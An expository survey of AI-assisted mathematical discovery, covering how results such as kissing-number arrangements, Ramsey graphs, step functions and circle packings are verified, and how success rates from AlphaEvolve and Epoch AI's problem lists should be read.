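### Kissing numbers

The kissing number in *n* dimensions is the largest number of non-overlapping balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. In the plane it is 6, as six coins fit exactly around a seventh. Outer balls don't overlap if their directions from the center are at least 60 degrees apart, so the problem is to find as many such directions as possible. AlphaEvolve found 593 in 11 dimensions, one more than the earlier record.

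Many balls in a good arrangement touch or nearly touch, so many angles are at or near 60 degrees, and floating-point arithmetic can't reliably distinguish 60 degrees from slightly less. A simple lemma avoids computing angles. If no two points in a set are closer to each other than the farthest point is to the origin, then all their directions are at least 60 degrees apart. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, the side between the two points is at least as long as each of the other sides, so the angle opposite it, at the origin, is the largest. The three angles add up to 180 degrees, so the largest is at least 60.

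If the points have whole-number coordinates, so do their squared lengths and squared distances, and a computer can compare them exactly. The six coins make a good example. Take the six ways of ordering the numbers 1, −1 and 0:

```
(1,-1,0)  (1,0,-1)  (0,1,-1)  (-1,1,0)  (-1,0,1)  (0,-1,1)
```

Each of the six points has squared length 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The first two differ by (0, −1, 1), whose squared length is also 2, and no pair is closer. The lemma therefore applies, and since all six points lie in the plane where the coordinates add up to zero, the kissing number in two dimensions is at least 6. For 593 points in 11 dimensions, the checker computes 593 lengths and 175,528 distances, which again takes a second or two.

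However, rounding to whole numbers can break an arrangement. No six points in the plane with whole-number coordinates pass this test, because they would have to form equilateral triangles with the origin, which points on a square grid never do. The example above avoids this problem by using a third coordinate. Loosely packed arrangements are easier to round, since each ball has a little room to move.

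AlphaEvolve's search used a penalty score instead of the exact test. Georgiev and colleagues put the centers of the outer balls at distance 2 from the origin and gave each overlapping pair a penalty of 2 minus the distance between their centers. The sum of the penalties measured how close an arrangement was to having no overlaps, which a yes-or-no test could not do. Once the sum fell below about 10⁻²⁰, they could use simple mathematical results to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

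*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents on a shared platform called EinsteinArena raised AlphaEvolve's record of 593 to 604 by building on one another's submissions, and that another multi-agent system later produced exact 604-point arrangements. A table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (2024) also gives 604, along with an upper bound of 868. AlphaEvolve's proof that 593 balls fit is still valid, but 593 is no longer the best lower bound.

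Checking every pair becomes impractical in high dimensions. Yang and colleagues report new lower bounds, found by an AI system called Qiushi Engine, for 19 of the dimensions from 25 to 55. Their arrangement in 55 dimensions has 53,301,140 points and therefore about 1.4 quadrillion pairs, so they rely on theorems that settle most pairs at once. One theorem covers arrangements built by extending an old one into new dimensions. Some old points stay where they are, others are replaced by several copies tilted into the new dimensions, and further points lie entirely in the new dimensions. A short argument shows that an unmoved point can never be too close to a tilted copy or a new point. Only the remaining pairs involving tilted copies and the conditions on the new points need further checks.

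In 45 dimensions, the points don't even need to be counted, because a theorem gives the size of the arrangement as 7,380,720 − 9*c*. A computer can find *c* by searching a graph with 1,128 vertices. The smallest possible *c* is 70, which gives 7,380,090 points. The new arrangement in 25 dimensions has only one more point than the old one. To make room for it, the system moved a layer of 552 points without changing the distances within the layer. The checks in 25 dimensions use interval arithmetic, which replaces each decimal with a range guaranteed to contain the true value.

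These bounds still rest on exact checks, but the checks are only part of the proof, so a mistake in a theorem would matter as much as a mistake in the code. Qiushi Engine carried out both the mathematical analysis and the verification. Yang and colleagues supply certificates and checking programs, so others can repeat the computations, but someone also has to read the theorems to check them.

### Step functions

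For one family of problems, a good choice of function guarantees that nothing can go wrong between the points that an evaluator tests.

Problem 6.2 in the collection of Georgiev and colleagues concerns non-negative functions *f* that are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. It asks for the largest constant *C* such that the peak of the self-convolution of *f* is always at least *C* times the square of the area under *f*. The self-convolution at a point *t* is the integral of *f*(*x*)*f*(*t* − *x*) over all *x*. If *f* is the probability density of a random number, its self-convolution is the density of the sum of two independent such numbers. The value of *C* is related to the size of sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums seldom coincide. For any such *f* with nonzero area, the peak of the self-convolution divided by the square of the area is an upper bound on *C*.

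Now let *f* be a step function, constant on each of *n* pieces of equal width. As *t* moves, the overlaps between pieces grow and shrink at a constant rate, so the graph of the self-convolution consists of straight segments between evenly spaced breakpoints. A straight segment is highest at one of its ends, so the peak is at a breakpoint, where the self-convolution is a finite sum. If the steps have heights *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the checker adds up the products *h*ᵢ*h*ⱼ for each value of *i* + *j*, takes the largest of these sums, multiplies it by 2*n* and divides by the square of the sum of the heights.

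With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the sums are 4, 4 and 1. The largest is 4 and the total height is 3, so *C* is at most 4 × 4/9, or about 1.778. Three steps of heights 8, 4 and 3 give the sums 64, 64, 64, 24 and 9, so *C* is at most 6 × 64/225, or about 1.707. Continuing this pattern with more steps brings the bound down towards π/2, about 1.571, which was once the conjectured value of *C*. Ten steps with better heights are enough to give a bound below π/2.

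Any list of non-negative heights defines a valid function, so someone can replace AlphaEvolve's decimals with nearby fractions and compute the bound exactly. This might change the bound in a distant decimal place, but it can't make the construction invalid. In the kissing number problem, rounding can make the spheres overlap. A published upper bound also has to be rounded up.

AlphaEvolve reduced the bound from about 1.51 to 1.5053 and later to 1.5032. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that the function behind the 1.5032 bound has 600 steps, and its own search refined that function slightly to reach 1.50314. In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reported 1.50286 with 30,000 steps. Checking a function directly takes 360,000 products for 600 steps and 900 million for 30,000 steps, which is still a modest computation.

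As with matrix multiplication, the previous record is less certain than the proof. Georgiev and colleagues give 1.50992 as the best bound before AlphaEvolve, while *Learning to Discover at Test Time* gives 1.50973. The new functions improve on both bounds.

These functions only bound *C* from above. A lower bound requires an argument about every possible *f*, and the best bound that Georgiev and colleagues cite is 1.28. *Grokability in five inequalities* (2026) has since improved it by tightening an estimate in an earlier proof. The language model Grok found the tighter estimate in response to a single prompt.

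A related problem is to find how closely a self-convolution can resemble a flat-topped block, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. The score requires the area under the squared self-convolution, which also has an exact formula. A segment of width *w* that goes from height *u* to height *v* contributes *w*(*u*² + *uv* + *v*²)/3. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Other researchers then reached 0.9015, and AlphaEvolve later reached 0.961 with 50,000 steps. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the EinsteinArena agents then reached 0.9626 by using finer and finer steps.

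### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(*r*, *s*) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees *r* people who all know one another or *s* people who are all strangers. In a graph whose vertices are the guests and whose edges join people who know each other, the first group is a clique and the second is an independent set. A graph on *n* vertices with no clique of size *r* and no independent set of size *s* proves that R(*r*, *s*) is at least *n* + 1. For example, if five people sit around a table and each knows only their two neighbors, no three all know one another and no three are all strangers, so R(3, 3) is at least 6.

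Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers. Most of the gains are small, such as R(3, 13) from 60 to 61 and R(4, 15) from 158 to 159, but R(4, 19) rose from 213 to 219. The search score increased with the size of the valid graph, with a large bonus for beating the record, and added up to half a point if a second, bigger graph had few forbidden groups. The bound depends only on the size of the valid graph.

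The bound for R(4, 15) comes from a graph with 158 vertices. Checking that it has no clique of 4 is easy, since there are only 25 million groups of four vertices. Checking that it has no independent set of 15 the same way would mean examining about 4 × 10²⁰ groups, which would take more than 11,000 years at a billion groups per second. An independent set is as simple to define as a cap set, but a checker can't feasibly go through every case.

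Practical checkers build an independent set one vertex at a time and abandon a partial set as soon as they can show that it cannot grow large enough. For instance, if the remaining candidates fall into five cliques, the set can gain at most five more vertices, because an independent set can include at most one vertex from each clique. This method is still exact because it skips only cases it has ruled out. Nagda and colleagues found that counting cliques did not limit their work at these sizes, and they published their graphs so that others can run their own checkers.

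Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252*, reports the computation needed to check a larger graph, with 251 vertices. Yu arranged the vertices in a circle and joined two of them if the distance between them along the circle is one of 32 chosen numbers. Every vertex then looks the same, so checking the surroundings of one is enough. In the party of five, person 0 knows 1 and 4, who don't know each other, so there is no group of three acquaintances. Person 0 doesn't know 2 and 3, who do know each other, so there is no group of three strangers either. In Yu's graph, a vertex's 64 neighbors must contain no clique of 3, and its 186 non-neighbors must contain no independent set of 19. The second check took 27 million search steps and 1.4 seconds on a desktop computer.

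Checking this result requires trusting more code than checking a cap set does. Yu's program packs the graph into strings of bits, uses several rules for abandoning partial sets and divides the work among twelve threads. A bug that abandoned one branch too early could make it report that no independent set exists, which is the answer Yu wanted. Yu ran it again on a copy of the graph with the vertices in a different order and got the same answer, but a faulty rule might fail in the same way on both. A slower program written by somebody else would be better evidence, and anyone can write one because the paper lists the 32 distances.

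Yu's graph also shows that a search's best score indicates little about the true limit. In March 2026 AlphaEvolve had raised the bound for R(4, 20) from 234 to 237. The program it evolved for this case concentrated on graphs with 180 to 240 vertices, so a graph with 251 vertices was outside its range. Yu found one in August by picking the distances from a pattern in the fifth powers of whole numbers, by analogy with an earlier graph for R(4, 22). The same graph improved the bound for R(4, 21), which had been 242 since 1999.

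### When the search also speeds up the checker

In earlier work, the same three researchers faced an exact check that was too slow to run inside the search. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) studied how close to the best answer a fast algorithm can get. One of their problems is to color the vertices of a graph with four colors so that as many edges as possible join different colors. They proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 98.7% of the maximum on every graph, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. The previous limit was 98.83%.

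Proofs like this translate a problem that is known to be hard into the new one. The translation replaces each condition in the old problem with a small structure called a gadget. A textbook example replaces the condition "*x* or *y* or *z*" with ten shorter ones and an extra variable *w*:

```
x            y            z            w
not (x and y)    not (y and z)    not (x and z)
x or not w       y or not w       z or not w
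```

If at least one of *x*, *y* and *z* is true, some choice of *w* satisfies seven of the ten. If all three are false, no choice of *w* satisfies more than six. Trying all 16 combinations of values for the four variables proves this, and the gap between seven and six transfers the difficulty of the old problem to the new one.

In the coloring problem, a gadget is a small graph, and the checker has to consider every way of coloring it. There are 4.8 million colorings for three colors and 14 vertices, and 275 billion for four colors and 19 vertices. Larger gadgets gave better results, so the speed of the checker limited what AlphaEvolve could find.

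Nagda and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve on the checker itself. They started with a simple brute-force program and scored each new version by the largest gadgets it could handle in about a second. Because a fast checker might give wrong answers, they tested each candidate on artificial gadgets from 20 random models and had a separate language model judge whether its code was correct. Incorrect checkers got through when either safeguard was used alone, but human inspection suggested that the two together were enough. For gadgets too large for brute force, the correct answers in the tests came from earlier evolved checkers that had already passed, so a mistake could in principle have carried over from one generation to the next.

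The evolved checkers were about 10,000 times as fast as the original program on their final gadgets. The three-color version got most of its speed from better use of the hardware, and the four-color version from skipping colorings that could not matter.

The published theorems don't depend on the fast checker being correct, because the researchers checked the final gadgets again with a brute-force program that goes through every case. Since a fast evaluation took on the order of a second, the slow one would take roughly three hours, which is practical for a final result but too slow for every candidate. The brute-force check catches any final gadget that the fast checker overrated. If the fast checker underrates a good gadget, the search discards it and nobody notices, but the published theorems are still correct.

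For some problems, Nagda and colleagues avoided the slow check altogether. One problem asks for a graph that has a special property and whose vertices can be split into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Finding the best split takes exponential time, so they had AlphaEvolve propose a split along with the graph. The evaluator then only had to test the property and count the edges between the groups. This allowed graphs with up to 163 vertices, where earlier researchers had stopped at 12. The proposed split might not be the best one for that graph, but it still proves a lower bound on the number of edges the best split cuts.

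These results need a longer argument to get from the gadget or graph to the theorem than any of the others do. For the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, AlphaEvolve's gadget improved a known hardness bound from 117/116 to 111/110. The researchers first had to rewrite an earlier proof so that everything it needed from the gadget became a finite list of conditions. Their conclusions about random graphs, drawn from the 163-vertex graphs and others like them, also depend on an unproved conjecture, so checking the graphs is not enough to prove those conclusions.

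Google Research's post about this work, *AI as a research partner*, says that a mathematical discovery made with AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm without human involvement or an expert who certifies it. These theorems needed both a computer to check the gadgets and people to check the arguments around them. Nagda and colleagues thank Uri Feige for finding an error in an earlier version of the appendix that proves their upper bounds for random graphs. They derived those bounds by mathematical analysis, not with AlphaEvolve.

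## Surveys of results across many problems

The records in the previous section are valid, but they are poor evidence of how often this kind of search succeeds, because researchers rarely publish papers about problems on which they made no progress. Estimating a success rate requires a survey, in which one team runs one system on many problems and reports the failures too.

Novikov and colleagues gave the first success rates for AlphaEvolve in its 2025 white paper, after running it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20% and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. Georgiev and colleagues extended the list to 67 problems, so the two surveys overlap. They set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. They summarize the outcomes in words, saying that AlphaEvolve matched the best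 known results in most cases, improved on them in several and fell short in others.

A success rate would depend on what counts as one problem. In the Heilbronn problem, the aim is to place *n* points in a region so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve beat none of the records for a square, one for an equilateral triangle (11 points) and two for the version that allows any convex region (13 and 14 points). This looks like a success if all the cases count as one problem, but most of the attempts on individual cases brought no improvement.

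### What a match can mean

Most outcomes are matches, and we can learn little about the search from some of them. Sendov's conjecture is that if all of a polynomial's roots lie within distance 1 of the origin, then every root has a critical point, where the derivative is zero, within distance 1 of it. The polynomial *z*ⁿ − 1 reaches this limit, because its roots are all at distance 1 from the origin and its only critical point is the origin. AlphaEvolve searched for a polynomial with a larger distance, which would have disproved the conjecture, and found *z*ⁿ − 1 and rotated copies of it. This result matches the best known bound but is also a failed attempt to find a counterexample.

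In other cases, the language model probably knew the answer. The Hausdorff–Young inequality limits the size of a function's Fourier transform, and mathematicians have proved that bell curves are the extreme case. AlphaEvolve proposed a bell curve immediately or after one or two steps, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the model recognizing the formula. In another test, they hid the problem and told AlphaEvolve only that the score had something to do with number theory. The problem concerned the number of primes up to *x* divided by *x*/log *x*, which approaches 1 as *x* grows. Elementary methods can prove lower bounds on this limit that come close to 1. AlphaEvolve worked out which number-theoretic function was relevant, but its score of 0.938 was well short of Sylvester's classical bound of 0.9926.

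A third kind of match occurs when the search can start from an existing method. One example is the problem of writing *N*! as a product of *N* factors with the smallest factor as large as possible. For 5! = 120, the best smallest factor is 2, as in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, because five factors of at least 3 would multiply to at least 243. Georgiev and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a program by Andrew Sutherland for *N* between 80 and 600. In two of their three setups, AlphaEvolve could call that program for its first attempt, which guaranteed at least a match. It did better than the program for 20 values of *N* that the survey lists. Other researchers later computed the exact answers, and AlphaEvolve had found the best possible factorization for 10 of those 20.

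It's also unclear how close a result has to be to count as a near match. For the Tammes problem, which asks how far apart *N* points on a sphere can be, AlphaEvolve's distance for 25 points was 0.71077615, compared with a best known distance of 0.71077616. For 200 points it was 0.2608, compared with 0.2610.

### Failures and expert hints

One clear failure involved sequences of +1s and −1s in which the running total of the terms in positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on must stay between −2 and 2 for every step *d*. Such a sequence can have at most 1,160 terms. The evaluator scored a candidate by the length of its longest valid opening stretch, plus a fraction for how close it came to continuing. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before progress slowed. The team then restarted it with the suggestion to try functions that are multiplicative or nearly so. In a multiplicative sequence,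 the term in position *mn* is the product of those in positions *m* and *n* whenever *m* and *n* share no factor. This run reached 380 terms in the same amount of time, which exceeds the 344-term limit for fully multiplicative sequences but is only a third of the maximum.

AlphaEvolve also fell short on a problem about sums and differences. The set {0, 1, 3} has six different sums of two members (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (−3 to 3). Seven is 6 to the power 1.086, and mathematicians want to know how large this exponent can be for a finite set of whole numbers. The best known construction uses a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and gives exponents as close as we like to about 1.2715. AlphaEvolve ran for a few hours without hints, did not find the simplex and reached about 1.21.

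A hint had its strongest effect on the problem of Nikodym sets. In the three-by-three grid from the cap set example, a set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid, in the set or not, lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The five vectors that contain a 2 form such a set. The point 00, for instance, lies on the line through 12 and 21. The same definition applies to a *q*-by-*q* grid over any finite field, a number system with *q* elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The goal is to leave as many of the *q*² points as possible out of the set.

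When *q* is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about *q*√*q* points. Georgiev and colleagues first gave AlphaEvolve the problem without any hints, and it found sets that leave out only on the order of *q* log *q*. They then reran the experiment and told it that a set leaving out about *q*√*q* points was possible, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out a constant fraction of *q*√*q*, and later several that leave out the full amount. For *q* = 10,201, which is 101 squared, *q* log *q* is about 94,000 and *q*√*q* is about 1,030,000.

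| Problem | Without the hint | With the hint | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points left out of a Nikodym set, *q* a square | order of *q* log *q* | about *q*√*q*, after hearing that this was possible | about *q*√*q* |
| Length of a ±1 sequence with totals between −2 and 2 | 200 | 380, after advice to try multiplicative functions | 1,160, the maximum |
| Lower bound on the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which concerns averages over intervals | 1.5 | about 1.533, after hints based on an earlier construction | 1.5675, the exact value |

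Such hints make the failure rate hard to interpret. With the same evaluator, adding one sentence to the prompt turned a failure on Nikodym sets into a match. That sentence could be written only because somebody had already solved the problem, and for an open record nobody knows the true target. Georgiev and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that good advice almost always improved the result significantly. This is their impression from many runs, not a controlled comparison between users. If it is right, the success rate in a survey depends on the people prompting the system as well as on the system itself, and other teams may get different rates.

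### Packing 26 circles in a square

A small tolerance in the evaluator can decide whether a result counts as a new record. One of AlphaEvolve's best-known problems is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In the white paper, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635.

An evaluator that uses floating-point arithmetic typically allows tiny overlaps, because rounding can make two touching circles appear to overlap. Suppose it accepts any overlap between two circles, and any protrusion beyond the square, of up to δ. Adding δ/2 to every radius in a valid packing creates overlaps of at most δ and protrusions of at most δ/2, so the evaluator accepts the result. This raises the sum of the 26 radii by 13δ without improving the arrangement. The tolerance can never add more than 26δ, because subtracting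 δ from every radius of an accepted packing removes all overlaps and protrusions.

With a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, the extra 13δ is 0.0013, more than the difference between 2.634 and 2.635. With a tolerance of one millionth, a search that exploits it fully gains between 0.000013 and 0.000026. That wouldn't affect the white paper's claim, but it matters for the later refinements. Georgiev and colleagues explain that they had published a simplified packing with shortened decimals, enough to improve the third decimal place. Other researchers then improved later decimal places, and a short new run of AlphaEvolve overtook them. Further gains, they write, depend largely on how much computing someone is willing to use.

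Totals from AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are therefore comparable in the fifth decimal place only if every packing has passed the same strict check, or if the circles have first been shrunk until none overlap. Reported scores don't show whether this was done. *CodeEvolve* reports its own runs of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve under matched settings and budgets, so one evaluator can score all three systems.

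Exact checking would remove the problem. As with kissing numbers, a checker can work with squared distances. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, it compares the squared distance between the centers with the square of the sum of the radii. It then tests each circle against the four sides, which takes 104 more comparisons. The radii usually have to be rounded down, which makes their total slightly smaller.

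Some numerical results can't be repaired by shrinking something. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial up to some degree has exactly the same average over the set as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸, and by that standard they improved on the literature with designs of degree 19 and 21. But the definition requires the error to be zero, and a small error doesn't prove that an exact design exists nearby. The paper calls these sets high-precision candidates and leaves certifying them to future work. A survey that reports them as improvements mixes them with results that are already proofs, such as valid circle packings.

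### Records already beaten or soon overtaken

Whether a result counts as an improvement also depends on what other researchers have found. One problem in both surveys asks how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. The answer is a constant, and each suitable function gives an upper bound on it. AlphaEvolve's white-paper bound of 0.3521 refined a construction that had given 0.353, but according to Georgiev and colleagues, other researchers had already obtained a much better bound of 0.32831 with a different family of polynomials. AlphaEvolve later used that family to reach 0.3216, but three mathematicians had meanwhile announced 0.3102 in unpublished work. Someone who searched only the published papers would have called 0.3216 a new record.

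Other records were real and short-lived. A second problem about sums and differences asks how large the set of differences can be when the set of sums is small. Any suitable finite set U of non-negative whole numbers that includes 0 gives a lower bound on the answer:

1 + log(*D*/*S*) / log(2*m* + 1)

Here *D* is the number of differences, *S* the number of sums and *m* the largest member. For {0, 1, 3} this is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.14465. AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 numbers and then to 1.1584 with 54,265 numbers. After the white paper appeared, two papers raised it to 1.173050 and 1.173077 using mathematical methods closer to those behind the original record.

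A record is a weaker achievement if a more traditional approach beats it within months, because that suggests few people had tried hard before. Being beaten doesn't count against the method, though, and the attention AlphaEvolve drew to these problems may have sped up the later work. A record that survives attempts to beat it isn't necessarily strong either. Damek Davis tested many optimization methods on AlphaEvolve's bound of 1.5032 for the step-function problem and could not improve it, but other AI systems later did.

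### Which problems enter a survey

Georgiev and colleagues mostly chose problems that they could restate as making some number as large or as small as possible, a form that many mathematical questions don't have. One exception was the Erdős–Gyárfás problem, which asks whether every finite graph in which each vertex has at least three neighbors contains a cycle whose length is a power of 2, such as 4 or 8. They scored graphs by how few such cycles they had, tried graphs with up to 40 vertices, and found no counterexample. Suggestions for problems came from colleagues and, in at least one case, from a literature search by an AI system, so the 67 problems aren't a random sample.

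For most of the problems, AlphaEvolve could reach only one of the two bounds. Sphere packing is one exception, because a well-chosen function can prove an upper limit on how densely spheres can fill space. AlphaEvolve reproduced the standard bounds of this type in low dimensions and improved on that baseline in higher ones, but set no new record. For kissing numbers, the team had no way to search for strong upper bounds. A success rate for constructions therefore doesn't measure progress on the other bound. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that existing ideas could already reach but that took too much time and effort, and that it is probably the wrong tool where a problem needs a new insight.

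### Epoch AI's unsolved problems

A fixed list of problems, chosen before any system attempts them, avoids part of the selection effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains two such lists. *About FrontierMath* describes the first, Open Problems, as a "denominator" that shows how common success is, whereas famous AI results show that it is possible.

Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviewed them. Each problem comes with its own checking program, which Epoch AI tests on related problems with known solutions. Some programs verify an exact object, such as a whole-number solution to an equation, while others give only strong numerical evidence. For example, if a problem asks for a much faster way to factor large numbers, the program can only confirm that the method works on particular numbers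 within a time limit. Epoch AI adds a result to its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form, because the object may not exist or may be too large to check.

The list had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Its clearest AI success concerns Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows position by position and adding the results gives zero. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form one, since 1 − 1 = 0. Nobody had known whether one with 668 rows exists. Checking a candidate means testing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications. The arithmetic is exact, so a candidate that passes a correct checker settles the question.

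An automatic evaluator can't settle who found the matrix. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch marked the problem as solved by AI on 12 August 2026, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. The label is provisional in case the people turn out to have contributed the main ideas. A day earlier, Epoch had credited humans with solving a problem about which symmetry groups a polynomial can have, because one of the researchers said the human and AI reasoning couldn't be sharply separated. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases and applied it to several problems.

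Epoch AI has also removed problems from the list. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* presented it as publishable in a specialist journal, but in July the group removed it for not being notable enough. It dropped two others because their checking programs could not reliably recognize a correct solution. Such errors are easy to overlook because a wrongly rejected solution looks like another failure by the AI system.

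The second list uses formal proof instead of custom programs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems that Bloom picked from the 652 then unsolved on his website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A solution is a proof or disproof in Lean that passes comparator, so the list can include problems where either one must cover infinitely many cases. The earlier list excluded most such problems because, as the accompanying paper *FrontierMath Erdős* explains, it accepts only problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find.

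Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra solved 5 problems in total, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. Two of the five solutions were disproofs. One disproof succeeded in all six attempts, while two of the proofs each succeeded in one attempt out of three, so a single run per problem can miss a solution the system can find.

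These rates of 3% and 7% are far below AlphaEvolve's 20%, but the problems were chosen differently. Bloom chose problems for their importance and difficulty, while the AlphaEvolve surveys favored problems with a score to improve, and improving a bound can be much easier than settling a question. The Lean requirement also makes the task harder. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the short proof could cite. A model that found the right argument but ran out of budget before formalizing it would score zero on Epoch AI's second list. Experts can judge ordinary proofs by reading them, but that takes their time for every attempt.

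## Turning numerical finds into proofs

Some of the finds in the surveys were not yet theorems when the search ended. AlphaEvolve's spherical designs were accurate only to within 10⁻⁸, and programs from generalizer mode had passed only at the sizes the evaluator tried. Turning such a find into a theorem takes an extra argument, which a person has to supply if a computer can't.

### Error bounds and interval arithmetic

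The function cos(2π*Nx*) − 1/2 is positive at every grid point *k*/*N* but negative at some points between them. With a known bound on a function's slope, a check at grid points can prove that the function is positive between them too. Suppose the slope is always between −*L* and *L*, and neighboring grid points are a distance *h* apart. If the value at a grid point is greater than *Lh*/2, the function is positive from there to the halfway points on both sides, because it can fall by at most *Lh*/2 over that distance.

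For the cosine function, *L* is 2π*N* and *h* is 1/*N*, so the grid values would have to exceed π. They are only 1/2, so the repaired check rejects the function. It also rejects the function on a finer grid, because the threshold drops below 1/2 only when each wave contains more than six grid points, and some of those points land where the function is negative.

A positive function can pass this test on a coarse grid. The slope of *x*² − *x* + 1/2 is 2*x* − 1, which stays between −1 and 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1, so *L* is 1. With a spacing of 1/4, the threshold is 1/8. The five grid values are 1/2, 5/16, 1/4, 5/16 and 1/2, all above the threshold, so five evaluations prove that the function is positive throughout the interval.

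The difficulty is finding *L*, the limit on the slope. Someone has to prove it, because estimating it from sampled points would bring back the original problem. Proving it by hand is tedious for a formula with dozens of terms that a program search has produced. Interval arithmetic, which computes with guaranteed ranges and was used in the kissing number checks in 25 dimensions, automates most of the work. To add two ranges, the program adds the lower ends and the upper ends. To subtract, it takes the first lower end minus the second upper end as the new lower end, and the first upper end minus the second lower end as the new upper end. It rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so rounding errors can only widen a range. When such a program compares 0.1 + 0.2 with 0.3, the two ranges overlap, and it reports that the comparison is inconclusive.

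A range can also stand for a whole stretch of inputs. The table applies this to *x*² − *x* + 1/2 by taking the smallest possible *x*², subtracting the largest possible *x* and adding 1/2:

| Range of *x* | Lower bound on the function |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2 |
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 − 1/4 + 1/2 = 1/4 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/16 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/16 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 − 3/4 + 1/2 = 0 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 9/16 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/16 |

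The first row is inconclusive because the calculation combines *x*² at *x* = 0 with *x* at *x* = 1, but *x* can't have both values at once. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds. Only the piece from 1/2 to 3/4 still fails, and cutting it in half gives lower bounds of 1/8 and 9/64, which completes the proof. For the cosine function, the same procedure soon reaches a small piece around a midpoint where even the upper bound is negative, which proves that the claim is false.

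Cutting the domain into smaller pieces never succeeds if the function touches zero. The function *x*² − *x* + 1/4 is never negative, because it equals (*x* − 1/2)². But on any piece that contains 1/2, however short, the calculation in the table gives a lower bound of zero or less. This matters for record-setting constructions because an optimizer tends to improve the score until some condition only just holds. The usual fixes are to rewrite the formula by hand or to accept a slightly worse score, for example by shrinking the circles in a packing until none overlap.

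### From an approximate solution to an exact one

The spherical designs are approximate solutions of equations, and whether an exact solution is nearby depends on the equation. At *x* = 0, the left side of *x*² + 10⁻⁹ = 0 differs from zero by only a billionth, less than the tolerance for the spherical designs, yet the equation has no real solution. At *x* = 1.4142, the left side of *x*² − 2 = 0 differs from zero by about 0.00004, some 38,000 times as much, but the exact solution √2 is close by.

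The slope determines whether this argument can turn an approximate solution into proof of an exact one. Near 1.4142, the slope of *x*² − 2 is at least 2.8, so moving 0.00002 to the right raises the value by at least 0.000056, more than the 0.00004 needed to reach zero. An exact solution therefore lies between 1.4142 and 1.41422. Near 0, the slope of *x*² + 10⁻⁹ is close to zero, so moving hardly changes the value and the argument does not show that a solution exists.

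Similar theorems cover systems with many unknowns. They require a bound on the error at the candidate, a bound on how strongly the equations respond to a change in the unknowns, and a bound on how quickly that response changes. If the error is small enough compared with the other two, an exact solution exists within a distance that the theorem specifies. Interval arithmetic can supply bounds that hold despite rounding. For a differential equation, the unknown is a function. A program finds an approximation described by finitely many numbers, and mathematicians then bound its error at every point and the equation's response, often partly on paper. They call the result a computer-assisted proof. The precision the numerical search needs depends on the response, so for a sensitive equation even an error near the limit of ordinary floating-point arithmetic may be too large.

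Georgiev and colleagues hope that AlphaEvolve will eventually find a candidate and then write the Lean code that proves it. They report that this is already possible in rare cases, and give the example of a construction that works for infinitely many sizes.

### A Kakeya construction for infinitely many primes

The example uses the same kind of arithmetic as cap sets, with any prime number *p* in place of 3. Vector entries are the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, and sums and products wrap around to 0 after *p* − 1. Repeatedly adding a nonzero vector to a starting point produces a line of *p* points, and the vector is the line's direction. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. In three dimensions with *p* = 5, there are 125 points and 31 directions.

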